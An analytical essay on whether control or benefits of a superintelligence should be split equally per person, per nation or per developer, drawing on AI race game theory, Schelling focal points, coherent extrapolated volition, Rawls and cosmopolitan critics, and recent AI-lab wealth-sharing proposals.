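# Equal shares of superintelligence per person, per nation or per developer

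## Dividing control of a superintelligence when the rivals cannot bargain

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything, so whoever controls it could control the future. A developer is any organisation, private or state, that is trying to build one. If a single developer succeeded first and kept control, everyone else would have to live on its terms. That prospect gives each developer, and each government with a developer in its country, a reason to rush, which makes development less safe.

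The rivals would have less reason to race if each believed that the winner would share control and had a fair idea of the shares, because losing would then be less bad. Even if they cannot negotiate a division, they might still arrive at one that is so obvious that each expects all the others to expect it. Equal division seems the natural candidate, but it could mean equal shares per person, per nation or per developer, which would give very different results.

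### Why the rivals might race

The simplest account of the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Two developers can each race or hold back. A developer that races wins the prize if its rival holds back, and at least avoids handing the prize over if its rival races too. So both race, and both take risks they would have avoided by working more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this reasoning but rejects it, arguing that racing is bad even for the developer that races, because it adds to the dangers and makes the opponent more likely to race ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's).

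Whether rivals race depends largely on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and allows the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence to be larger than that. The winner's advantage varies separately from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. When the states rate the harm of catastrophe as low and are nearly level, the only stable outcome is a race, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than catastrophe. When they rate the harm as very high, both pause. Roussel and colleagues call the region in between "Trust", where both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that if it pauses,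 the other will take the risk of racing and win.

The model also has a region in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for that pattern. In its laboratory game, participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also adjusted to their opponent's earlier choices.

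Similar results hold for firms. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms whose advance raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. The paper cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria because each firm does best by doing what the other does, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect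 of each other. All these models have two players and stylised payoffs, so they don't establish which case the real developers are in.

An expected division reduces the winner's advantage by whatever the loser can count on keeping. Roussel and colleagues find that the smaller this advantage is, the less harmful a catastrophe has to be for a joint pause to be stable. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie and a 20 percent chance of nothing. The expected amount of pie is the same, but the certain share is better because the last fifth of a very large pie adds far less value than the first.

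The risk of catastrophe strengthens the case for dividing control rather than racing. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to win a race, the race has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and rivals who have settled on a division can take the time to avoid this. If catastrophe counts as worth nothing, an assumption that favours racing, each rival expects 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 of the prize from a race, which is less than the certain half it would get from an equal split. A favourite with probability *p* of winning if there is no catastrophe expects 0.85*p*, which exceeds one half only when *p* is above about 0.59. On these numbers, a developer that confident would turn down an equal split unless it dislikes gambling or thinks catastrophe is much worse than defeat.

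The calculation also assumes that the winner will keep to the division once it has the power to ignore it. For this reason, Forethought discusses "credible commitments" to share, and checking compliance by tracking computing power and researchers. Even if the rivals expect a particular division because it is a focal point, that expectation cannot by itself make the winner keep to it.

### Settling on a division without talks

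Antitrust law may prevent the rivals from bargaining, even though their chief executives often talk in public. In September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Four consumers promptly sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint cites the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. AI companies did ask Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, but the Trump administration treated the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber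 of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law allows such cooperation.

These disputes are about how fast to develop AI, but firms that face a lawsuit over slowing down together are unlikely to face less legal trouble if they agree on how to divide control of a superintelligence.

Between states, distrust is a bigger obstacle than law. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official on why America cannot pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that both companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together.

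Rivals that cannot hold binding talks are left with tacit bargaining, in which each side guesses what division the others will accept. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, introduced the idea with a couple who lose each other in a store without having agreed where to meet. The husband gains nothing by asking where his wife would normally go, because she will go where she thinks he will look for her, and she knows that he is puzzling over the same question. They still have a good chance of meeting, perhaps at the lost-and-found desk, because each can be sure the other will think of it. Such an option is called a focal point, or Schelling point. People expect each other to pick it because it stands out to all of them and they all know that it does. How strongly it stands out is its salience. Schelling adds that the couple cannot meet at the lost and found if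 the store has several, and much of the dispute over equal shares depends on this problem.

Unlike the couple, who both want to meet, rivals want different things. Schelling tested that case too. He told pairs of people that they could have $100 if they could divide it without communicating. Each person wrote down a claim. If the two claims totaled $100 or less, both got what they had claimed; otherwise neither got anything. Economists call this a demand game. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50, and two of the remaining four claimed $49 and $49.99.

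He then posed a version in which one person has an income of $100, the other has $150, and they must split a $25 tax bill, again without talking. As Schelling points out, the problem has the same logic as the $100 one, because it amounts to dividing a $25 refund. But now 7 of 10 people in the poorer role and 5 of 6 in the richer role settled on $10 and $15. Mentioning the incomes was enough to change the most common answer from an equal amount per person to an equal rate per dollar earned. The samples were small and informal, but they suggest that there may be no single equal division until something in the situation shows the parties what to count.

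Focal points may matter even to rivals who can talk. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) restates Schelling's argument that talks with a fixed deadline turn into tacit bargaining at the end, when each side must make a last demand with no time left for a reply. If everyone knows which division would stand out at that moment, that division is likely to stand out earlier too.

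### The unit and the stake

"Equal shares" is therefore an incomplete instruction. It leaves out the unit of division (whether each person, each nation or each developer gets one share) and the stake (what the parties divide). With a superintelligence, the stake could be weight in the AI's goals, votes over its use, or the income and resources it yields.

The best-known proposal for giving people weight in a superintelligence's goals is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought longer. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. Extrapolation carries this kind of correction much further, through better knowledge,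 longer reflection and the wish to be a better person, and the AI acts where the results agree across people. The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions go into the process. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki page, takes this base to be the humans who now exist. The 2004 text lists among its aims "Avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", meaning the process that the programmers set running at the start. The fear of a fight over the AI's design was therefore part of the proposal from early on, and Yudkowsky uses it in his argument for including everyone.

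Having weight in a superintelligence's goals is different from having a vote. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent, which an ordinary majority vote would not allow. Infants can have weight because it doesn't require them to do anything, whereas somebody has to cast a vote. A vote's worth also depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority, a party with a third of the votes decides nothing if a single party has the other two thirds. But a party with a third of the income can save it, spend it or pass it on, whoever holds the rest. The choice of unit arises here too. Forethought observes that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and that they might go to countries, companies or individuals.

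A rule that suits one stake may therefore suit another badly. Paying developers for what they built is a familiar way to divide income, but letting three companies each set a third of a superintelligence's goals is much harder to defend. One vote per nation makes sense if governments do the voting, but giving each nation equal weight in the AI's goals requires an account of what a nation wants beyond what its people want. People who agree on "equal shares" may also have different stakes in mind and disagree without noticing.

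### Four nations and three developers

A small example shows how the units conflict. Four nations, A, B, C and D, have 100 people between them. Nation A hosts two developers and B hosts one; C and D have none. The shares below are percentages of the stake, whatever it is.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Developers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share with one unit per person** | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
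| **Share with one unit per nation** | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Share with one unit per developer** | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |

A and B do best with equal shares per developer, C with equal shares per nation, and D with equal shares per person. These preferences vary in strength. A gets more than six times as much per developer as per person, while B gains only 3.3 points from the same change and might not fight hard for it. Each row divides the stake equally by its own unit but unequally by the other two. One share per nation works out to 2.5 percent of the stake per person in A and 0.625 percent per person in D, a ratio of four to one.

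If the four play Schelling's demand game and each claims the share it would get under its favourite rule for equal division, the claims are 66.7, 33.3, 25 and 40. These add up to 165, more than the 100 available, so everybody gets nothing.

The outcome depends on who counts as a party. If only A and B do, they favour the same rule and their claims total exactly 100. C and D have no developer and so cannot threaten to win the race, but a country can have leverage without leading it. Forethought points to Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which hold essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain.

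The example simplifies by crediting each developer's share to its host nation. A company's owners may live abroad, and its government may not be able to direct it. This changes who receives the income and can change who controls the vote. If A directs both of its developers, it has two thirds of the votes in the bottom row and can decide without B. If the two developers vote independently, no one has a majority alone, and B's developer can form one with either of them.

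## The case for one equal share per living person

Yudkowsky's Arbital page on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) makes the fullest argument for equal shares per person. On that page, a share means weight in the superintelligence's goals. The argument depends on people having to choose whose goals count before anybody knows what the AI would do with them.

### Why extrapolate everyone

He starts with two scientists who disagree about a fact. Millikan believes that an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, while the fictional Nannikan believes it is a million times smaller. Neither wants an AI to take the other's figure as given, and neither would be happy with a compromise. They can still agree to give the AI sound rules for weighing evidence and let it work out the answer. Such an agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced a result.

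CEV is meant to do the same for disputes about values. Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated volitions to differ in places, and each would like the AI to follow their own. But they also need Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. Alice can't tell them that morality requires them to favour her volition over Bob's, because nobody has computed either one and Bob can say the same about his. She might persuade them if they believed that her volition would agree with theirs more often than Bob's would. But if they want an AI that agrees with their own volitions, they have no reason to settle for Alice's. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolating everyone is then the "obvious Schelling point". Those who agree on it now can set up commitments and checks so that Dennis and Evelyn, who will be working on the AI later, keep to it.

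The argument shows why Alice can't get the AI for herself, but not why she can't form a coalition. She could offer Carol and Dennis a deal in which the AI extrapolates only the three of them, giving each a third of the weight instead of a fifth. The five-way split is protected because five people can form only one group of five but ten different groups of three, none of which stands out. That protection would fail if something marked out a smaller group, for example if Alice, Carol and Dennis had paid for the project or were the only three Americans.

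People with equal weight can still have unequal influence on a particular question. Yudkowsky refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party has a limited amount of influence and can use much of it on the decision it cares about most. A small minority that cares strongly about animals could therefore stop cruelty that hardly benefits anyone else.

The details of such a scheme can undo the equality. In Bostrom's original version, each party has an equal chance of being randomly made dictator if negotiations fail. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, a breakdown in negotiations gives the other 99 percent an expected value of 0.99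 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Because that is worse than nothing, they would surrender the entire future to the 1 percent to avoid a breakdown.

### Who counts as everyone

Critics ask why the extrapolation base should include only living humans. Yudkowsky considers adding mammals, the dead and all sapient beings in the universe.

On mammals, he says that people might be wrong to think animals deserve weight, and that if people are right, their own extrapolated volitions will protect animals anyway. He adds that animals' volitions might be horrifying. For instance, animals might choose to rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. But he sees that a project's staff could use the same reasoning to leave out the rest of humanity, since the staff might be wrong to think outsiders deserve weight, and outsiders' volitions might contain horrors too.

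So he relies instead on an argument about avoiding conflict. People who care about animals can spend some of their own weight on protecting them, and others may think it unfair to fix the result in advance. Animals don't sponsor the project or permit it to go ahead, and they won't get angry at people who try to take over the world. Sapient beings elsewhere also can't protest or withdraw their support.

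The dead are a harder case because some of them contributed. Yudkowsky mentions I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about machine superintelligence in the 1960s. The volitions of dead people are also unlikely to be alien. Yudkowsky still leaves the dead out because living people form a simple circle that includes everyone in the current political process. He adds that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us".

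Yudkowsky includes very young children and uncontacted tribes, even though they, like the dead, won't rebuke anyone for leaving them out. He also includes any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) whom future technology could bring back. He argues that ignoring powerless living people seems more like being a jerk than ignoring the dead does, that these people will be present in the future, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple.

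This defence uses two criteria, the ability to protest and simplicity, and they don't pick out the same group.

| | Can they protest? | Is the boundary still simple with them in? | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who know about AI | Yes, with very unequal force | Yes | In |
| Young children, uncontacted tribes | No | Yes | In |
| Revivable cryonics patients | No | No, the law counts them as dead | In |
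| Everyone who has died | No | Fairly, though early humans are a problem | Out |
| Living mammals | No | Yes, "all living mammals" is as short as "all living people" | Out |

If the ability to protest were the only criterion, infants would get nothing. That criterion would also favour unequal shares, since a head of state can obstruct an AI project far more effectively than a subsistence farmer can. Simplicity alone doesn't determine who should get a share, because "all living mammals" and "the project's staff" are simple categories too.

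Yudkowsky's other reasons for including infants don't justify excluding animals and people not yet born. He says parents would take offence on their infants' behalf, but activists take offence on behalf of animals, and he tells them to use their own weight for the animals. He could tell parents to do the same for their infants. He also says infants will be present in the future, which distinguishes them from the dead but not from young chimpanzees, and would also include people born next year.

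The two criteria are compatible if they are applied in order. The group that receives shares must include everyone who can protest, and the parties then choose the smallest such group that is simple to define. That group is living people. It includes infants because any minimum age would start an argument about what the age should be. It probably excludes cryonics patients, and copied digital minds would make even "living people" hard to apply. This reasoning is coherent, but it only determines who gets a share. People with more power to protest can still ask for more than an equal share, and the only answer to them so far is that unequal shares would be harder to agree on.

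### Habryka's defence and the missing precedent

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, defended that answer in 2025 in a comment on *Moral Alignment*, a post which proposed that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings, not just humans. Habryka thought that people who object to a humans-only CEV were confusing morality with game theory. In his view, everyone would ideally like the AI to extrapolate only their own volition. They include other people because they have to coordinate with them to build it, which they don't have to do with animals. He allowed in a footnote that powerful AI systems might have to be included for the same reason.

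An objector replied that a bargain among those who matter to the outcome would probably give far too much weight to heads of state and employees of AI companies. The objector knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by weighting everyone in the world equally, and added that most democracies don't even weight their own citizens equally. The objector thought it much more likely that a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, would negotiate some ad hoc distribution.

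Habryka answered that complicated details make coordination harder, because the more there is to specify, the more likely people are to fight over the choice by racing to build the AI first. He considered almost any reasonable allocation so much better than a fight that he didn't want to quibble, and he was willing to back another rule if it stood out more. Another participant said that if vegans insisted on including animals, ancestor worshippers the dead and longtermists future people, and each group refused to join otherwise, nobody would agree on anything and the powerful would get their way.

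He also argued that the AI's instructions are a natural place for auditing, which favours simple principles. Rivals who distrust each other would want to check what the winner had told the AI to do, and one sentence about equal weight is easier to check than a long schedule of special shares. This is a good reason to expect a short rule, but "one share per nation" is just as short, and a rule naming three developers may be the easiest to check. The auditors would also have to confirm that the AI was extrapolating eight billion people, which is much harder than reading the instruction.

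Habryka also argued that one person, one vote is already close to how people govern themselves, so extending it to the world would be a relatively small step. Another commenter replied that governments had empowered their citizens out of self-interest, because free and productive people made their countries richer. China has since grown rich without doing so, and AI may make human labour less valuable. A different commenter pointed out that countries don't hold referendums on whether to fire nuclear weapons. The reply was that a nuclear launch has to be fast, while choosing an AI's values does not.

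The point about labour is a serious concern for the future of democracy, but it does less to weaken one person, one vote as a focal point. A rule can stand out because everyone grew up with it, even after the conditions that produced it have gone. Extending the rule from a country to the world is a bigger difficulty, because voters are used to being equal to their fellow citizens and no election has ever given everyone on Earth an equal vote.

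The objection about the missing precedent is probably right for negotiations, where powerful people can trade their way to a complicated division that suits them. Rivals who can't talk can't propose such a division to one another, so they need one that each can think of alone. The lack of a precedent therefore matters less in tacit bargaining, though it still matters, because people are less likely to think of a rule that nobody has used on this scale. Habryka doubted that even a negotiated, highly unequal division would hold, since he expected people to panic and race before they accepted one.

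### Equal slices of compute and income

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has repeatedly suggested giving everyone an equal share of AI, though not a share in setting its goals. In 2024, as TechSpot reported, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he raised the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, though he doubted it would be necessary.

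Altman was more specific in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Theo Von. According to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, he proposed dividing the world's AI capacity into tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and distributing a portion equally among all eight billion people. Each would get a trillion tokens to use, sell or pool with others. This is a true per-person rule, but it covers only part of the capacity, and Altman didn't say who would control the rest. Equal shares could also become very unequal, because people could sell their tokens, which they couldn't do with their weight in CEV.

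By 2026, Altman's proposals had moved towards financial assets and towards Americans. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would pay returns directly to citizens, whatever their existing wealth. The Decoder notes that the paper is mostly about the United States, although it says that solutions must eventually be global. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) recounts that in May Altman said fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and favoured giving citizens compute or a stake in a public wealth fund. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that a universal basic income could draw on taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

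In July 2026, Altman suggested that each leading AI company put 5 percent of its shares into a US sovereign fund, as Moon reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026), carrying a Euronews report, valued OpenAI's 5 percent at about $42.6 billion and traced Altman's idea of a public fund to Alaska, which shares part of its oil revenue among its residents every year. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the offer far too small and wanted a one-off 50 percent tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The investor Scott Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, complained that all such plans leave the shares with the government and don't explain what an individual citizen would receive.

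Who counts makes a large difference to each share, even when the sum is as modest as $42.6 billion. An equal split would give each person about $125 if it covered only the roughly 340 million Americans, but about $5 if it covered all eight billion people in the world.

| Proposal | Stake | Who gets an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic compute (Altman, 2024) | Computing power | "Everybody" |
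| Tokens (Altman, 2025) | Part of the world's AI capacity | Everyone on Earth |
| Public Wealth Fund (OpenAI, April 2026) | Returns on investments | Citizens, mainly American |
| 5 percent of each company (Altman, July 2026) | Company shares | Not specified; the US government holds the shares |

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a new fund to which the company committed 5 percent of its shares in October, subject to stockholder approval. The board can add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. The fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations", so Anthropic would choose who benefits and nobody would be entitled to an equal share.

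The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign with more than 1,000 signatories, calls for an unconditional income for everyone, paid from the gains of AI. It argues that everyone helped make AI, through the writing, images and music that developers used for training and the public research behind the technology. This supports giving everyone a share, but a prolific novelist has contributed more training data than a newborn, so equal shares need a different justification.

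These proposals are some evidence that an equal amount for each person comes readily to mind when developers think about sharing. They are weaker evidence that rivals would converge on it. In less than a year, Altman went from proposing computing power for everyone on Earth to proposing returns on investments for mostly Americans. A Chinese developer would have trouble guessing which version OpenAI would follow after winning. The developers would also keep control of the AI under all of these proposals, so a rival that feared domination would have almost as much reason to race as before.

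### What nations and developers cannot offer

Equal shares per person have an advantage when each share is a weight in an AI's goals. An AI could extrapolate what a person wants, but a rule that gives a share to a nation or a company must also specify whose wants count inside it.

One equal share per person also gives every living person the same standing. Equal shares per developer leave out nearly everybody, and equal shares per nation make a person's weight depend on their nation's population, as in the example with four nations.

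Finally, the rule gives the people who propose it no more than anyone else. If the head of one of three developers proposed equal shares per developer, that company would get a third of the total, and outsiders would have an obvious reason to reject the proposal. Under equal shares per person, the same executive would get about one eight-billionth. Governments are less neutral, because those with large populations gain more for their people as a whole, but each of their citizens still gets the same share as a foreigner.

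## The case for one equal share per nation

Governments can sign treaties and inspect data centres, which eight billion individuals can't do. They also control chip exports and armies, and can order a developer on their territory to stop work. Any division of a superintelligence would need their consent, so they might as well receive the shares, and the simplest division gives each government the same amount.

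### A list that already exists

A rule of one share per nation can use a list that every foreign ministry already has, the 193 members of the United Nations. Unlike a rule of one share per person, it doesn't require anyone to decide whether infants or cryonics patients count. States also already treat one another as formal equals, however much they differ in size. This doctrine is called sovereign equality, and the UN General Assembly follows it by giving each member one vote. The jurist Emer de Vattel defended it in 1758 by arguing that a small republic is as much a sovereign state as a powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant.

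Equal shares per person have no such global precedent. Diplomats who have never heard of coherent extrapolated volition know that Malta and China each have one vote in the UN General Assembly, and they know that every other diplomat knows it too. Tacit bargaining depends on that kind of shared knowledge, whether or not one vote per nation is fair.

In his lecture *The Law of Peoples* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls gave a similar practical reason for basing a theory of international justice on peoples instead of individuals. He argued that peoples organised by governments already exist all over the world, and that principles for relations between these peoples are feasible only if the peoples and their governments can accept them.

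The list leaves out Taiwan, which has leverage over chips but isn't a UN member. A more serious problem is that the two arguments in the practical case apply to different groups. Control over chips and armies matters mainly for a handful of governments, while sovereign equality covers all 193. One share per nation would give the United States and China half each if they were the only parties, but only about 0.52 percent each if there were 193. In the earlier example of two evenly matched rivals, each could expect 42.5 percent of the prize from racing. Neither would trade that for half a percent unless it thought catastrophe far worse than defeat or had little use for more than a small share. Equal shares per person have the same problem, though less severely, since Americans would get 4.2 percent between them and the Chinese 17 percent.

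### Rawls's equal peoples

Rawls developed the moral side of the case in a book with the same title as the lecture, *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls, 1999). He imagines a meeting, called the original position, where representatives choose principles without knowing the facts that would let them favour their own side. In his theory of justice within a country, each representative speaks for a citizen. For relations between countries, he imagines a second meeting where each speaks for a people, meaning a society with its own government and a shared political life. These representatives don't know the size of their people's population or territory, or how strong their people is. They adopt eight principles, one of which makes peoples equal parties to the agreements that bind them.

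Rawls has several reasons for treating peoples as the parties. Land tends to deteriorate unless somebody is responsible for it and bears the loss, and a people's government takes on that responsibility. Peoples also have a self-respect, based on their history and culture, that makes them insist on being recognized as equals. And no people would agree to a principle under which another people's benefits could outweigh its hardships. A small nation has a comparable reason to fear equal shares per person. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, would have about one millionth of the total weight and could lose every dispute, including one over its own survival.

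In another of Rawls's examples, two societies start out equally rich and equally large. In one, women gradually choose to have fewer children, and some decades later it is twice as wealthy as the other. Rawls finds it unacceptable to tax the richer society to benefit the other when both chose freely. Equal shares per person could have a similar effect if the population count were updated, because a larger part of the total would go to whichever society grew faster. With equal shares per nation, a nation's share would stay the same whatever its birth rate.

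Rawls does not go as far as equal shares, however. He says that equal peoples can agree to inequalities in the institutions they run together, and he expects larger peoples to contribute more and receive proportionately more. This comes close to equal shares per person if contributions follow population, but it favours the countries that build the system if contributions follow money or computing power. A defender of equal national shares therefore needs a further argument, perhaps that weight in a superintelligence's goals is more like political independence than like a return on a joint project. That is plausible for goals and votes, since a nation with very little weight in either might not stay independent for long, but much less plausible for income.

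### The cosmopolitan reply

Cosmopolitans, who think that justice is ultimately owed to individuals wherever they live, object that Rawls chose the wrong parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes the political theorist Charles Beitz, who argued in 1979 that economic and political interdependence had made the world a single scheme of cooperation. He thought borders don't limit what people owe one another, so the representatives shouldn't know which country they are choosing for.

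The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994), grants for the sake of argument that borders should exist and stay where they are, but asks why they should make so much difference to people's lives. Being born in Kansas rather than Iowa hardly matters, but being born Mexican rather than American matters a great deal, and Pogge considers nationality at birth as morally arbitrary as sex or skin colour. The size of one's nation is just as arbitrary, since an Indian did nothing to acquire more than a billion compatriots.

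*The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, a later paper by Pogge, adds that Rawls counts only the interests of individuals within a country, but gives those interests no weight between countries and never adequately explains the change. Pogge also finds it unclear which groups count as peoples, and mentions the Kurds, the Maori and the Sami. Rawls admits only "well-ordered" peoples to his second meeting, so his list is shorter than the UN's. A division meant to prevent a race can't exclude a government that has a leading developer just because its constitution falls short of Rawls's standard.

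In the earlier example of four nations with 10, 30, 20 and 40 people, the representatives' choice depends on who sends them. If a representative is equally likely to speak for any of the four nations and wants as much as possible per citizen, equal national shares offer each citizen (2.5 + 0.83 + 1.25 + 0.625) / 4 = 1.3 percent of the stake, averaged across the nations. A representative willing to gamble would prefer that to the certain 1 percent from equal shares per person. If the representative instead speaks for one person, who could be any of the hundred, equal national shares offer exactly 1 percent on average, with a 40 percent chance of ending up in D, where each person gets least. A cautious representative would then take the certain 1 percent. Rawls's own representatives care about independence and just institutions rather than maximising anything per citizen, but an AI's income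 or goals would affect citizens in many other ways.

Rawls answers the complaint that borders are arbitrary by arguing that without a world state there must be boundaries somewhere, and somebody has to look after what lies inside them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics of the cosmopolitans deny that the world is one scheme of cooperation in the relevant sense. Brian Barry remarked that the spice trade didn't unite East and West. Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel tie strong demands for economic equality to the state's power to coerce its citizens, which trading partners don't have over one another.

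These defences are weaker when applied to a superintelligence. A people may be entitled to the results of its own saving and care for its land, but most nations would have done little to produce the superintelligence. And if inequality needs special justification because of coercion, then inequality under a system able to direct everybody's future would need that justification worldwide. Beitz and Pogge have the better argument on fairness, but it weakens the case for the rule as a focal point much less, since a meeting place can be arbitrary and still be the one everybody thinks of.

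### One Tuvaluan and 155,000 Indians

The difference in how much weight each citizen would get is a bigger threat to the rule, because governments of large countries can calculate it too. Worldometer, a statistics site, puts India's 2026 population at about 1.477 billion. Tuvalu has the fewest people of any UN member. According to GeoRank, which compiles UN projections, it lost 1,470 people between 2015 and 2025, a fall of 13.4 percent, which leaves about 9,500. Under equal national shares, one citizen of Tuvalu would have as much weight as about 155,000 citizens of India.

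| | Population | Share with one unit per nation | Share with one unit per person | Weight of one citizen under national shares (India = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 9,500 | 0.52% | 0.0001% | 155,000 |
| United States | 349 million | 0.52% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| China | 1,413 million | 0.52% | 17.0% | 1.05 |
| India | 1,477 million | 0.52% | 17.8% | 1 |

The imbalance extends beyond extreme cases like Tuvalu. By Worldometer's figures, the seven most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) have 51 percent of the world's people, but they would get 7 of 193 shares, or 3.6 percent.

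Equal national shares would have the starkest effects on income. If a superintelligence yielded a trillion dollars a year and every nation received the same amount, Tuvalu would get about $545,000 per citizen and India about $3.50. Equal votes are easier to accept, because a single vote from Tuvalu rarely decides anything. But a coalition of small states could still outvote nations containing most of the world's people, and a government that expected this would have a strong reason to keep the superintelligence for itself.

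### From governments to citizens

Even those figures assume that each government passes its share on evenly, which the rule doesn't require. Pogge examines this problem in his own plan to tax natural resources globally and give the proceeds to the governments of the poorest societies. An honest government could use the money to cut taxes or spend more on schools and health care, but a corrupt one could spend it on services it would have paid for anyway and let its rulers keep the domestic tax revenue it saved. An audit of the international money wouldn't reveal this, because all of it would have been spent on public services.

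Pogge would cut off such a government and send the money through UN agencies or charities. If nothing worked, he would spend it in another country. An unconditional national share rules this out. The parties could add conditions, but someone would then have to judge how every government treats its people, and the rule would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

With votes, a citizen's influence depends on their country's political system. One commenter on *Moral Alignment* expected that a leader challenged over an AI's values would say that people who disliked those values should have voted for somebody else. Citizens of a dictatorship wouldn't have had that chance.

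Giving each nation equal weight in an AI's goals raises a different difficulty, which comes from Rawls himself. He holds that only the citizens and associations of a liberal society, not the society as a whole, have an overall conception of the good life. An AI instructed to extrapolate what such a nation wants would find that it wants security, independence and just institutions, but would have to consult the citizens about almost everything else. The designers could give citizens equal weight within each nation. This would help an Indian against India's officials, but it would not change the ratio of 155,000 to one.

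Governments might still prefer equal national shares when their citizens would do better under another rule. India's people would have 17.8 percent of the weight under equal shares per person, but their government might control none of it. Under equal national shares, the government would control 0.52 percent. An official who cares mainly about the government's own power could reasonably choose the second rule. Pogge points out that large inequalities between countries already give politicians in poor countries more to gain from pleasing rich foreign governments and companies than from serving their compatriots. Such politicians could sell a vote over a superintelligence for a lot of money.

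This divergence is bad for citizens, but it may help the rule serve as a focal point. Governments would be guessing what other governments will accept, and each knows that the others would like to receive shares themselves.

### Equal votes and unequal returns

Proposals to put artificial general intelligence (AGI) under international control also make governments members, but members don't necessarily get equal shares. Justin Bullock's *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) examines a scenario in which a Global AGI Agency is the main controller of the world's only AGI. The UN, the engineers' association IEEE, and a coalition of governments and private companies would support the agency. Bullock's plan calls for collaboration across "key AI powers and companies", which gives some participants more prominence than one place per nation would. Its summary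 includes mechanisms for democratic accountability and lists representation and fairness among ten challenges, but sets no formula for seats, votes or benefits. The philosopher William MacAskill's proposal, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, uses weighted shares.

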